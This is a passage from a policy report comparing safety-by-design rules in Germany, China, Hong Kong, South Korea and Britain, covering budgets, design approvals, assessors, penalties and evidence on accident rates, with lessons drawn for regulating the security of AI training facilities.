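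where p is still the chance of needing the measure, r the price of the retrofit and L the loss from downtime. With an invented q of one in 1,000 and a $10 billion site at stake, the accident risk adds $10 million to the expected cost of each retrofit. That is small beside a long shutdown, but it could be decisive for a cheap measure such as a separate battery room.

There seems to be no good public evidence on how many private South Korean centers have separated their batteries, or on whether the rules have reduced the damage from fires. Inspection results could at least show how many centers have separated them.

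### Germany's efficiency and heat rules

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets targets for a data center's performance and mostly lets the developer decide how to meet them. The act applies to data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kilowatts. Those that open from July 1, 2026, have to meet two targets. The first concerns power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used / energy used by the computers

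A site's total power draw may not exceed 1.2 times what its computers use, so a site whose computers use 100 megawatts can draw at most 120. The second target is to reuse at least 10 percent of the energy, usually by supplying heat to nearby buildings. This share rises to 15 percent for sites opening from July 2027 and 20 percent from July 2028. At 10 percent, a site drawing 120 megawatts would have to find users for 12 megawatts of heat.

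The developer can largely meet the first target through the choice of cooling system. The second depends more on location, because a remote site with cheap power may have no one nearby to use its heat. The act therefore contains exceptions, including one for cases where the operator of a local heating network does not accept an offer of heat within six months. A site can then comply while releasing all its heat into the air. If it still has equipment ready to hand over the heat, the rule is close to a requirement that the site be ready to supply heat.

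Existing data centers face easier requirements. They must reach a PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030, with no fixed quota for reusing heat. This is a compromise between exempting existing sites entirely and applying the same rules to everyone. Older sites must make improvements that they can achieve by changing their cooling, but they don't have to move closer to a customer for their heat.

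The targets may not last, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what European Union law requires. That would bring back a cost test, since EU law requires data centers above 1 megawatt to use their waste heat unless this is technically or economically infeasible. A developer planning a site in 2025 therefore had reason to doubt that the quota would still apply when the site opened, and little reason to pay for a heat connection early. The figures given here are from the 2023 act and may have been amended since.

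There is also no meaningful compliance data for the new sites. Under the 2023 act, a data center has two years after opening to reach the required PUE as an annual average, so one that opened in July 2026 has until July 2028. Until then, its approved plans and predicted efficiency show only compliance on paper.

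## China's rule that safety be designed, built and budgeted with the project

China's Work Safety Law obliges developers to budget for protective measures, which neither US air permits nor Germany's efficiency act does. Under Article 31, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021), companies must design, build and start using safety facilities together with the main project, and the investment "shall be included in the budgetary estimates". The requirement to do these three things together with the main project is known as the "three simultaneities". Combined with the budget duty, it is the closest existing match to a costed requirement.

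The article covers new construction, renovations and expansions, and it is not limited to dangerous industries. A company that builds a data center in China therefore appears to have this duty. But the law covers workplace accidents, so the safety facilities would be things like fire protection, not defenses against the theft of model weights.

Article 31 sets no minimum safety budget and does not reserve the money. A company could budget a small amount, or budget a reasonable amount and later spend it on something else. The priced safety items in some Hong Kong construction contracts are stricter, because the contractor earns the money by doing the safety work.

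Article 23 requires certain companies to set aside money for safety after a project opens, spend it only on improving safety conditions and record it truthfully as a cost. An AI facility would need this operating money as well as a construction budget, which can pay for shielded walls but not for the guards and monitoring staff who work there afterward.

### From feasibility study to acceptance

For most projects, these articles impose the duty but do not require officials to check compliance. Oversight is much closer for mines, metal smelters and facilities that make or store dangerous goods. The State Administration of Work Safety's *Measures for the Supervision and Administration of Work Safety in Construction Projects* (2012, amended 2015) set out the steps for chemical projects.

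A newer law, in effect since May 1, 2026, ranks above those measures. China Daily's *Safety priority in dedicated chemicals law* (2025) describes it as the country's first comprehensive law on hazardous chemical safety. Article 24 of the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国危险化学品安全法* (2025), repeats the three simultaneities and the budget duty. The table combines the measures with the new law and uses the law where they differ.

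| Stage | What the owner does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Hires a qualified firm to assess the hazards | The firm writes the report |
| Before preliminary design | Applies for a review of the site and the process | Safety officials, within 20 working days |
| Before detailed design | Submits the design of the safety facilities | Safety officials, normally within 20 working days |
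| Construction | Follows the approved design and reapplies for changes that may reduce safety | Safety officials, for those changes |
| Trial operation, from 30 days to a year | Runs the plant and hires a second firm to assess it | The second firm writes the report |
| Acceptance | Assembles experts and inspects the safety facilities | The owner, under official supervision |
| Operation | Hires a firm for a new assessment every three years and publishes the report | The firm writes the report |

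The first hold point comes before the owner has a preliminary design. Officials must refuse a project if the assessment misses major hazards, if the site is too close to its neighbors or if the owner has not settled on the main process. A review of an AI facility at this stage could still change the site, the number of halls and the position of the shielded rooms. The EPA's proposal to let US developers put up building shells before they have an air permit would instead allow construction to start before the check is complete.

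At the second hold point, officials must reject a design that leaves out any of the assessor's recommendations without a sufficient reason, much as a US applicant has to justify rejecting the strictest pollution control. The measures also allow owners who build in phases to go through the reviews in phases, which would suit data center campuses that open hall by hall.

The final check is weaker because the owner runs it. The owner chooses the experts, gives them the documents and declares whether the facilities have passed. Officials must supervise this process and verify the results, but the measures do not require their agreement. Companies that produce hazardous chemicals also need a safety license before they start production, which gives officials another chance to object.

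The new law does more to keep protections working than the budget duty does. Companies must install monitoring systems that connect to the authorities' systems, and they may not switch off alarms or tamper with the data. An operator has to plan for this connection during design, and inspectors can use it for as long as the plant runs. A similar connection at an AI facility could show inspectors whether the cap on outbound data was still in place, but it would also create another route for data to leave a closed network.

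Existing plants face looser rules than new ones but are not fully exempt. *How China is establishing a new COMAH system* (Swords and Liang, 2020) describes a 2018 national standard that limits the risk a chemical facility may impose on people nearby. At places such as hospitals, the yearly risk of death from a new, rebuilt or expanded facility may be at most 3 in 10 million. For a facility already in service, the limit is ten times higher, at 3 in a million. Under the new law, existing plants that are too close to homes, schools or other listed places must fix the problem by a deadline, and local governments can make them move or close.

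Under the chemical measures, updating a plant's main equipment counts as a renovation, which brings the project back under review. The same definition could bring an old AI site under review each time it replaced its chips, as with major modifications under the US air rules.

### Assessors chosen by the owner

The owner chooses both assessment firms and presumably pays them, though the measures do not specify who pays. The second firm must be different from the first, so it does not assess its own earlier work. But a firm that finds expensive problems may still lose its next customer to a more lenient competitor.

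The main deterrent is the penalty for false reports. If a firm has earned more than 100,000 yuan illegally, Article 92 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* lets authorities confiscate the gains and add a fine of two to five times as much. Let F be the fee for a false report, k the multiple used for the fine and d the chance that the authorities catch the firm. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, its expected profit is

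F − d(1 + k)F

which is positive whenever d is below 1/(1 + k). With the smallest fine, a false report pays if the authorities catch fewer than one in three. With the largest, it pays if they catch fewer than one in six.

The other sanctions are probably more frightening. The firm loses its qualification, and the firm and the people responsible are banned from such work for five years, or for life in serious cases. The firm also shares liability for any damage. But all these sanctions depend on someone discovering that the report was false, which may not happen until there is an accident if the report is well written.

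A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself and billing the owner. This would matter even more for AI facilities, because few firms know how to test a shielded room or a bandwidth cap, and those firms would each depend on a handful of very large customers. China's system is still more independent than the SL5 Standard, which lets a company's own security chief approve the rooms without an outside assessment.

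### The penalties

Article 98 of the Work Safety Law lists four breaches by mines, smelters and dangerous-goods projects: skipping the safety assessment, having no approved safety design, departing from the approved design, and opening before the safety facilities pass acceptance. Article 99 of the new chemicals law has a similar list of five breaches. Neither list includes leaving safety out of the budget.

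| Breach of the Work Safety Law | First penalty for the company | If it misses the deadline to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four breaches in Article 98 | Order to stop work, and a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | Fine of 500,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Too little money to meet the required safety conditions | Order to provide the money | Order to stop production |
| Safety equipment that is badly installed, untested or switched off | Order to correct it, and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan | Fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |

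These articles therefore penalize underfunding of safety only when the company's safety conditions fall below the legal standard. If an accident follows, the person in charge loses their job. This gives executives a personal reason to fund safety, but an inspector has little basis for punishing a company just because its project budget has no safety entry.

The top fine of 1 million yuan is about $157,000 at the 2021 exchange rate. The Carnegie study estimates that a delay in opening a 100-megawatt US AI site costs about $1.4 million a day, nearly nine times as much, so a developer would worry far more about the order to stop building than about the fine.

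China Daily's *Heavier penalties included in amendment to Workplace Safety Law* reports that since September 2021, companies that refuse to correct a violation have also faced a new fine every day. At 500,000 yuan a day, a month of fines would total about $2.3 million.

If a company ignores an order to stop and there is a real risk of an accident, officials can have its electricity cut off, normally with 24 hours' notice. That would quickly shut down a data center on the public grid, but perhaps not one with its own turbines, like xAI's.

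Penalties are heavier for skipping a step before opening than for neglecting equipment afterward, so companies have a stronger incentive to get the approvals than to keep the equipment working. For example, the initial fine a company risks for opening without acceptance is ten times the one it risks for later switching off an alarm.

### Why official compliance rates can mislead

City safety departments carry out the project reviews and also supply the figures by which others judge their work. Each January they report on the previous year's reviews to their province, which reports to the national agency in February.

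Compliance can also look better than it is when the rate leaves out projects that officials don't know about. In an invented example, 1,000 chemical projects start in a year. Owners of 100 never apply for a review, and 880 of the other 900 projects pass acceptance. The compliance rate is 98 percent among the projects officials know about but only 88 percent among all projects. Neither figure measures whether the equipment still works a year later.

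Officials also have reasons not to look for violations. *The Impact of Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms on Bureaucratic Inertia* (Biddulph, 2019) describes local agencies that are understaffed and under pressure to protect economic growth. When the resulting harm becomes politically unacceptable, the central government orders a temporary campaign of strict enforcement. A compliance rate measured during a campaign would be a poor guide to compliance in an ordinary year.

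Personal liability can discourage enforcement too. In labor inspection, officials can be punished if a company successfully challenges a penalty they imposed. But under the Work Safety Law, officials can also be demoted or dismissed for approving a project that fails to meet the legal conditions. An official may decide it is safest to demand complete paperwork and avoid visiting the site.

Shanghai appears to be trying to correct this. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau's 2026 work plan, *2026年上海市危险化学品安全监管工作要点*, calls for on-site re-checks of project safety reviews. It also forbids companies from presenting a factory as a storage project to avoid the rule that new chemical production must be in a chemical park. xAI's use of trailers raised the same difficulty.

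### The explosions at Tianjin and Xiangshui

Two disasters show that approvals can give little protection when officials and owners ignore their conditions. On August 12, 2015, a fire at a dangerous-goods warehouse in the port of Tianjin set off two explosions that killed 173 people, injured 798 and destroyed 304 buildings. Swords and Liang summarize a study of the accident by Chinese chemical engineers and a European Commission specialist. According to the study, nitrocellulose, a flammable material that the company had stored improperly, caught fire in the summer heat, and the fire spread to ammonium nitrate nearby.

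Some failures dated from before the warehouse began operating. Officials had illegally approved the site for dangerous goods, and it was closer to other buildings than planning rules allowed. Once the warehouse was operating, the company stored more than its permit allowed, did not keep incompatible goods apart and let containers block the way for fire engines. Swords and Liang conclude that the rules existed but people in Tianjin "just" did not follow them.

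An honest review of the plans could have kept the explosion from reaching so many buildings, because greater distance would have protected them however the operator ran the site, but it could not have prevented the overstocking. A budget entry for safety would probably not have changed either outcome, since the owner's main failures were building in the wrong place and storing too much.

The explosion at the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui in 2019 killed 78 people and injured more than 640. *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on industrial accidents, reports that the national safety agency had listed several faults at the plant in February 2018. Production facilities were incomplete, control cabinets and monitoring rooms were not set up properly, and workers in special jobs had not passed the required tests. An as-built check is meant to catch the first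 two faults before a plant opens.

The plant had also received ten penalties for environmental violations, with fines of at least 1.6 million yuan, or about $250,000. The estimated loss from the explosion was $284 million, more than 1,000 times as much. In April 2018 state television exposed the plant's pollution, and it closed for four months. It exploded about six months after it reopened. Inspectors evidently knew the plant was troubled, but no one kept it closed until the owner had fixed the faults they found.

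### When pollution rules compete with safety

Chen and colleagues argue that stricter environmental enforcement contributed to accidents like the one at Xiangshui. China's 2014 revision of its Environmental Protection Law removed a cap of 1 million yuan on fines and introduced daily penalties, which totalled more than 800 million yuan in 2016. China did not introduce comparable daily fines for safety violations until 2021. A company short of money therefore had good reason to pay for pollution controls first and cut safety spending.

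To test this, Chen and colleagues collected newspaper reports of industrial accidents from 2008 to 2017. They used difference-in-differences, comparing heavily polluting industries with cleaner ones in each city before and after the revision. The cleaner industries were used to estimate what would have happened in the polluting ones without the revision. Accident trends in the two groups were similar until 2014. Afterward, accidents in heavily polluting industries were about 60.4 percent higher than estimated.

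The average city had only 0.212 reported accidents a year in heavily polluting industries, so a 60 percent rise would mean roughly one more accident per city every eight years.

Other results fit this explanation. The increase was larger in heavily polluting industries than in moderately polluting ones, and larger in 47 cities that the government had chosen for stricter air pollution control. The increase also appeared among accidents with three or fewer deaths. Publicly listed companies in polluting industries cut their safety spending relative to other companies after 2014.

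That last result matters for rules that require safety to be budgeted, because the spending measure was the special reserve that companies hold for safety costs. If companies under pressure reduced even this reserve, giving the money a separate line in the accounts did not fully protect it.

The study's result is uncertain because newspapers miss some accidents. Censorship also grew stricter during the period, which would distort the result if censors treated polluting industries differently, and reporters may have paid more attention to chemical plants after Tianjin. The government amended the Work Safety Law in 2014, which may have affected dangerous industries more than others. Total reported accidents fell after 2013, so the increase the study found is only relative to cleaner industries. The Xiangshui case is also ambiguous, because a company that repeatedly broke pollution rules may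 have been careless about everything.

Developers of AI facilities could still plausibly face this incentive. If fines were high for missing an efficiency target and low for missing a security requirement, a developer over budget would probably cut security.

### What the rule has done to the number of deaths

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell 97 percent, from 7,016 in 1994 to 228 in 2020, according to Chen and colleagues. The Work Safety Law took effect partway through this period, in November 2002, and mines are among the projects that need official approval of their safety design. Too much else changed over the same period to attribute the fall to the law.

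The closure of small mines is the clearest example. *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (Wang, 2006) found that large state-owned mines had safety records as good as those in advanced countries, while small private or illegal mines were extremely dangerous. The government closed more than 50,000 small mines between 1997 and 2001, before the law existed.

Closing small mines can greatly reduce deaths even if no remaining mine becomes safer. Suppose large mines produce 500 million tons of coal a year with one death per million tons, and small mines produce another 500 million tons with eight deaths per million. Together they have 4,500 deaths a year. If the government closes half of the small mines, deaths fall by 44 percent, to 2,500.

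The chemical industry has seen similar closures. Swords and Liang report that one province closed 579 companies in 2019 alone. Inspection campaigns, richer companies and workers moving into safer jobs would also have reduced deaths. The three simultaneities apply nationwide, so researchers can't compare regions with and without the rule.

The death counts are hard to compare too. Wang gives 16,497 workplace deaths for 2004, Chen and colleagues give more than 83,000 for 2009, and Biddulph gives 41,000 for 2016. The 2004 count almost certainly covers fewer kinds of accident than the 2009 count, so the difference does not reflect a fivefold increase in deaths. Chen and colleagues add that the government stopped publishing information on industrial accidents in 2018.

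The rule may well have saved lives, particularly by keeping dangerous plants away from homes, but nobody can tell from these figures how many. A better test would compare chemical plants approved shortly before the new law took effect in May 2026 with those approved shortly after.

### The Cybersecurity Law's version

China applies the same principle to computer security. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law, as it took effect in 2017, requires builders of critical information infrastructure to plan, build and use security measures at the same time as the infrastructure itself. The term covers systems whose failure or loss of data could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The examples listed in the law come from communications, energy, transport, water, finance and government services.

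This duty is more relevant to the security of AI training facilities than anything in the Work Safety Law. It begins at planning, which could be early enough to affect the choice of site and the network layout. However, the article does not require the developer to include the cost of the measures in the project budget, and it leaves the measures to other rules and standards.

The duty applies to an AI computing center only if the regulator for its sector has designated it as critical infrastructure. Under regulations from 2021, the regulator tells the operator and the police ministry about the decision but does not have to publish a list of designated sites. It is therefore unclear whether the authorities have applied the duty to AI computing centers, and outsiders may be unable to find out which sites it covers.

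## Construction: priced safety items, designers' duties and approval before building

China's budget rule makes developers include safety in the project estimate but doesn't reserve the money. Hong Kong's government goes further in its construction contracts by setting a price for each safety item and paying the contractor only for what it delivers. South Korea requires a minimum safety budget, and Britain gives designers legal duties. In England, builders of tall housing must get a regulator's approval of the design before starting construction.

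Only the Hong Kong scheme is associated with lower injury rates on the work it covers, and much of that difference seems to predate the scheme. The evidence on Britain's design duties mostly covers working practices and opinions, and the evidence on England's approvals covers applications and waiting times. The Hong Kong, Korean and British rules mainly protect construction workers, while England's approvals protect future residents, which is closer to the purpose of a rule for AI facilities.

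### How Hong Kong pays for safety

A contractor who includes the full cost of guardrails, training and safety staff in a bid may lose to one who leaves most of it out. Hong Kong's public works departments began removing these costs from competitive bidding in 1995. Under the Pay for Safety Scheme, the client lists safety items at fixed prices in the tender documents, and every bidder uses the same list. The Construction Industry Council (2012), a statutory body, estimates that the items typically come to 0.5 to 2 percent of the project sum.

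Take an invented contract of HK$500 million that lasts 100 weeks, with 1.5 percent for safety.

| Safety item | Price | How the contractor earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | HK$0.5 million | Writes a plan for this site and keeps it up to date |
| Safety officers | HK$2 million | Employs enough registered officers |
| Training | HK$0.6 million | Holds the sessions |
| Safety committees | HK$0.4 million | Holds regular meetings and completes the agreed actions |
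| Weekly safety walks | HK$4 million | Inspects the site with the client and fixes the defects they find |

Suppose two bidders each need HK$492.5 million for everything except safety. A careful one would spend the full HK$7.5 million on safety and a careless one only HK$1.5 million. In an ordinary tender, the careless bidder wins with a bid HK$6 million lower. Under the scheme, both bids come to HK$500 million, so leaving out safety gives no price advantage.

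The safety walks usually account for most of the money, in this case HK$40,000 a week. The contractor gets nothing for that week if it doesn't fix the defects within the agreed time, so it has a financial reason to replace a missing guardrail for HK$10,000. A HK$100,000 repair costs more than one week's payment, but if the defect is still there at later walks, the contractor will have lost HK$120,000 after three weeks.

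A contractor that lost all 100 weekly payments would still give up only 0.8 percent of the contract price, and one that was badly behind schedule might accept that. The Hong Kong Housing Authority, which has used the scheme in its building contracts since 2000, later tied payments to safety audit scores and reduced them after fatal accidents.

The scheme depends on a client that wants safety and can withhold money from a contractor that might skimp on it. An AI company that builds its own training facility is the client, and if it doesn't value a protection, it has little reason to price it realistically or to refuse payment for poor work. The scheme would suit a government landlord or a security-conscious tenant better.

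### Accident rates on public works

The Development Bureau, which oversees Hong Kong's public works, recorded 4.8 accidents per 1,000 workers on those projects in 2025, compared with 21.3 across the construction industry. The Construction Industry Council credits the scheme with substantially improving contractors' safety performance.

Older figures make this less convincing. Records of the Hong Kong Urban Council, a former municipal body, show an injury rate of 69 per 1,000 workers on government building projects in 1994, before the scheme could have had much effect. *Land, Public Works and Utilities*, a government review, reports that the rate on public works was less than 30 percent of the industry average in the year to July 1997.

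| Period | Public works, per 1,000 workers | Whole industry, per 1,000 workers | Public works as a share of the industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 (public) and 1995 (industry) | 69 | 236 | 29% |
| Year to July 1997 | Not given | Not given | Under 30% |
| 2016 | 10.5 | 34.5 | 30% |
| 2018 | 11.6 | 31.7 | 37% |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 29.0 | 23% |
| 2025 | 4.8 | 21.3 | 23% |

If the scheme had produced the gap, the share should have dropped as more contracts adopted the scheme. It was about 30 percent both at the start and two decades later, although both rates fell greatly. Public works did improve faster in 2019, when their rate fell by 42 percent. But the scheme was more than 20 years old by then, so something else probably explains that change.

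The comparison could also hide a benefit. The 1994 figure covers only one department's buildings, and the industry rate includes public works. Housing Authority sites adopted the scheme in 2000, and associations of private developers and contractors launched a voluntary version in 2005. If the scheme worked, it would have lowered the industry rate too, keeping the share steady.

A later edition of *Land, Public Works and Utilities* describes other changes made at the same time, including contracts that required daily cleaning and weekly tidying of sites, and a new tender system that considered more than price. In 2002 the accident rate on public works fell 30 percent to 24 per 1,000, and the industry rate fell by a similar amount. The Development Bureau sets a limit for the accident rate on public works and checks monthly figures against it. It also monitors contractors, while the Labour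 Department carries out its own inspections, according to the Office of the Ombudsman (2025). Contractors on public sites therefore get more oversight, whatever the payment terms.

Injury rates are not a reliable guide to deaths either. On the government building projects in the Urban Council's records, the injury rate fell from 69 to 48 between 1994 and 1995, but the death rate rose from zero. A few deaths can change the death rate a lot, so one year's rise means little. Contractors who want more public work may also have a reason not to report minor injuries, which are easier to hide than deaths.

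### South Korea's compulsory safety budget

South Korea sets a total for safety instead of pricing each item. Lee, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *건설업 산업안전보건관리비의 현황 및 문제점 분석*, date the rule to February 1988. It now covers projects worth at least 20 million won, about the price of a small car. The client calculates

safety budget = rate × (direct labor cost + material cost)

and includes the result in the contract as a separate expense. Lim, Won and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to improve usage items to enhance the operational effectiveness*, list the rates that applied before a revision in 2024 and 2025. For most general building projects above 5 billion won, the rate was 1.97 percent. An invented 20-billion-won project with 14 billion won of labor and materials would need a safety budget of 276 million won, or 1.4 percent of the contract. That is within the Hong Kong range.

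The contractor may spend the money on only eight purposes, including safety managers' pay, safety equipment and training, and the client does not cover other uses. The labor ministry refuses items that also help with the work, so a head lamp for dark places does not qualify even though it may prevent a fall. Lim and colleagues consulted 21 people from clients, builders and safety bodies, and 18 wanted a wider list. The three who opposed this warned that wider use could leave too little for essential equipment.

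Inspections have found plenty of misuse. In August 2002 South Korea's labor ministry checked 661 sites, imposed 86 fines and issued 232 correction orders. One client had budgeted nothing for safety, and one contractor had falsified invoices. The ministry chose these sites because they had poor records, so the results do not show how common misuse is overall.

Lim Chun-han (2020), in *[2020 National Audit] Safety Management Expenses at Construction Sites Not Properly Used*, reports 5,123 violations from 2017 to 2019. The worst cases involved 766 companies that had misspent more than 10 million won or had not kept detailed accounts. Of these, 693 had had an accident at the site. Inspectors mostly visit sites after an accident, so most of the offenders they catch will have had one, whether or not misuse causes accidents.

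Companies may still misallocate the money they spend on permitted items. *Towards Effective Safety Cost Budgeting for Apartment Construction* found that companies do not match spending to accident risk, and that they spend much of the money near the beginning or end of a project. Some of the late spending may be an attempt to use up the remaining budget.

Subcontracting can also shrink the budget before it reaches the workers. The South Korean government's *노동안전 종합대책* (2025), a national safety plan, describes a demolition job priced at 280,000 won per 3.3 square meters. After a chain of illegal subcontracts, the company that did the work got 40,000 won. The plan also quotes a complaint that companies often collect signatures for safety training they have not properly given. When inspectors find breaches of safety duties before an accident, courts almost always impose a fine, averaging 1.3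 million won, which is less than half a percent of the safety budget in the earlier example.

Lee and colleagues say the rule contributed greatly to lowering the construction accident rate. But in more recent figures from Lim and colleagues, deaths per 10,000 construction workers rose from 1.30 in 2015 to 2.00 in 2020, while the rate across all industries fell. The rule had been in force for decades by then, so it did not cause the rise, but a guaranteed budget did not prevent it. Construction accounted for 286 of South Korea's 605 workplace deaths in 2025, according to the newspaper Asia Economy.

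The South Korean government plans to check more closely for misuse, make main contractors budget for their subcontractors' safety, and extend the rule to other industries such as shipbuilding. It may also raise the rates. Higher rates would help sites that run short of money, but payment would still depend mainly on the contractor showing that the money went to a permitted purpose. That is easier to fake than the joint site inspection on which the largest payment in Hong Kong depends.

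### Britain's duties on designers

Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations (CDM) apply to clients and designers as well as contractors, because a contractor can put guardrails around a roof but usually cannot change the shape of the building. The regulations date from 1994 and took effect in 1995. Until then, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), people generally thought site safety was the contractor's responsibility alone.

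A designer has to eliminate foreseeable risks where reasonably practicable, reduce those that remain, and tell the builders about them. For example, an architect can make the wall around a flat roof about 1.1 meters high so that it works as a guardrail. The wall protects roofers during construction and maintenance crews for as long as the building stands, without anyone having to remember to put up a separate guardrail.

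The three versions of the regulations each created a different role for coordinating safety during design. The 1994 version created a planning supervisor. The 2007 version replaced this role with a CDM coordinator, who advised the client. Since 2015 the job has belonged to a principal designer, who is part of the design team and controls the work before construction. The government apparently wanted the person coordinating safety to be able to change the drawings.

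The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not approve designs under these rules. Designers judge for themselves what is reasonably practicable, and an inspector may never see the options they rejected. A designer can appear to comply by filling in a risk register after making all the important decisions.

HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* found that design, management and site practices improved between 2006 and 2010. The regulations added costs, but respondents rated the benefits higher than the costs. Those years included a deep recession, which changed how much building took place and which firms survived, so the regulations may not explain all of the improvement. Respondents who had spent years applying the regulations may also have overrated their benefits.

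Engineers were less satisfied. ICE's *CDM 2015 3 years on* refers to persistent concerns about inefficiency and a general lack of safety improvement after more than 20 years and three versions of the regulations. HSE has since reviewed the 2015 regulations twice. Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review* reports that the second review found gaps in compliance but none that justified changing the rules. HSE also commissioned a survey of how principal designers work in practice, *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*.

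The main findings of these evaluations are about what people do and think. There seems to be no good study of whether the design duties reduced injuries on similar projects.

### Behm's count of deaths linked to design

People who want designers to have such duties often cite a 2005 study by Michael Behm, an American safety researcher, which linked 42 percent of 224 US construction deaths to design. The study followed his 2004 dissertation, *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*. *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) compares the study with a European estimate of about 60 percent. The European estimate covers more than design because it includes other decisions made before work reached the site, such as how companies organized the work.

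A link to design does not mean a better design would have prevented the death. A reviewer who knows which roof edge a worker fell from can easily think of a wall that would have stopped the fall, but the architect had to pick out that edge from hundreds of possible hazards. Even with the wall, the worker might have fallen through a skylight instead.

The study also has no comparison group. Suppose 42 percent of the projects with a death lacked some protective design feature. If 42 percent of projects without a death also lacked it, its absence would not help explain the deaths. To check this, a researcher would have to examine similar projects where nobody died, preferably without knowing which projects had a death.

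Reviewers' findings also depend on which causes they consider. In a follow-up report, Behm notes that an earlier American study by Abdelhamid and Everett traced accidents to management and site conditions but did not consider design. Lingard and colleagues' warning about researchers who look for design causes applies equally to those who look only at the site.

The 42 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a law would achieve than to a forecast. If a law got designers to make half of the relevant changes, and each change had a 50 percent chance of preventing the death, it would prevent about 10 percent of deaths. Those two assumptions are illustrative, but any realistic ones would also give a figure below 42 percent. Behm recommended safer design as part of a wider safety program, and the evidence supports that better than the claim that design alone could prevent two-fifths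 of deaths.

The same problem will arise when investigators review security failures at AI facilities. After a theft of model weights, they will almost certainly find a design change that would have stopped it. They would also need to know how many facilities lacked that protection and had no weights stolen.

### England's approval before building

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. Parliament later created the Building Safety Regulator and three checks called gateways. Gateway 1 comes at the planning stage, Gateway 2 before construction and Gateway 3 before anyone moves in. The rules apply to "higher-risk" buildings, which are at least 18 meters or seven stories high and contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count.

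Gateway 2 has been a full hold point since October 2023, so work may not start until the regulator agrees that the design meets the building regulations. By law, the regulator must decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer.

The regulator has often missed these limits by a wide margin. In August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39 percent of the applications it decided, according to Fire Safety Matters' *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026). By March 2026 the median had fallen to 22 weeks and the approval rate was 61 percent, according to the regulator's *Building control approval application data March 2026* (2026). The table below shows figures for May 11 to August 1, 2026 from FIS (2026), a trade body for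 interior contractors, with a calculation added in the fifth column.

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Invalid or withdrawn | Approved as a share of all closed applications | Median time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 15 | 68% | 22 weeks |
| Refurbishment and other work on existing buildings | 166 | 77% | 257 | 30% | 32 weeks |
| Repair of fire safety defects | 110 | 85% | 19 | About 72% | 34 weeks |
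| Health service buildings | 19 | 84% | 9 | 57% | 24 weeks |

The headline approval rate across all four types was 82 percent, excluding 300 applications that the regulator ruled invalid or the applicant withdrew. Including them would bring the rate below 50 percent. An applicant can correct and resubmit an invalid application, but the builder's total wait is then longer than the published median.

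### Slow regulator or poor applications?

Industry bodies complain mainly about delay. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) reports 1,367 live applications at the start of May. In the previous 12 weeks, the regulator had received 740 applications and closed 621. At that rate, it would need about six months to clear the backlog even with no new ones. NFRC (2026), a roofing trade body, reported in May that the median approval time for repairs to unsafe buildings had risen from 36 to 46 weeks, and partly attributed this to pressure on the regulator's resources.

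The regulator replies that many applications are poor. *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026) describes invalid ones as "lacking basic detail". NFRC says applications often omit items such as design details, the fire strategy and an explanation of how the builder will control construction.

The regulator's case is strong on refurbishment, where applicants withdrew or did not complete about 60 percent of applications, but weaker on new buildings. In the spring of 2026 the median rejection took six weeks and the median approval took 22 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The regulator therefore rejected unacceptable designs well within the limit, and the long waits were for designs good enough to pass. It may have spent some of that time getting missing information from applicants. But the median halved within a year of the regulator reorganizing its work, so the old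 process probably caused much of the delay.

The main reform for new buildings was an Innovation Unit, set up in August 2025 to handle their applications. For refurbishment, the regulator began sending applications out for assessment in batches. Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026) reports that the first 82 batch decisions took a median of 11 weeks, much closer to the eight-week limit. However, 758 cases had entered the process, and the easiest may have been decided first. The regulator also introduced a plan for fire safety repairs, which helped cut the number of undecided 2024 applications from 42 to 20 by the spring.

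New-build approvals still take ten weeks longer than the law allows. Such a delay would cost a 100-megawatt AI site almost $100 million, based on the Carnegie study's figures. Unusual designs may take longer than the published medians. The regulator now tracks complex new buildings separately, with a median of 32 weeks, and AI facilities with shielded rooms and closed networks would probably all count as complex at first.

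Factors other than approval also delay construction. In what appears to be its latest update, *Building control approval application data*, the regulator counts 24,689 homes under construction and 24,833 that it has approved but builders have not started. Some of those builders may have received approval only recently, while others may be short of money or buyers.

None of these figures measure fire safety. The regulator aimed to approve at least 65 percent of applications in 2026 and has comfortably exceeded that. Applicants may have learned to submit better designs, or officials may have become more lenient under pressure to get homes built, and either would raise the approval rate. Outside engineers could test which happened by re-examining a sample of approved designs from 2025 and 2026 without knowing the year of each. Gateway 3 could also show whether builders followed the approved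 designs, but many of the buildings are not finished.

The hold point can even prolong a known danger. Replacing combustible cladding on an occupied block also needs approval, and the median wait in the summer of 2026 was 34 weeks, during which residents may have to live with the defect. A similar rule for AI facilities could delay an operator that wanted to add shielding or fix a weakness in the network, unless the regulator had a faster procedure for changes that reduce risk.

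## Offshore platforms and chemical plants

Offshore oil and gas platforms have a longer record than England's Gateway 2, which is too new to show whether approved safety features still work years later. British operators have needed the regulator to accept a safety case since the 1990s. From 2004 to 2007, inspectors checked whether crews at nearly 100 installations were maintaining the safety equipment. At more than half, the plant was in poor condition.

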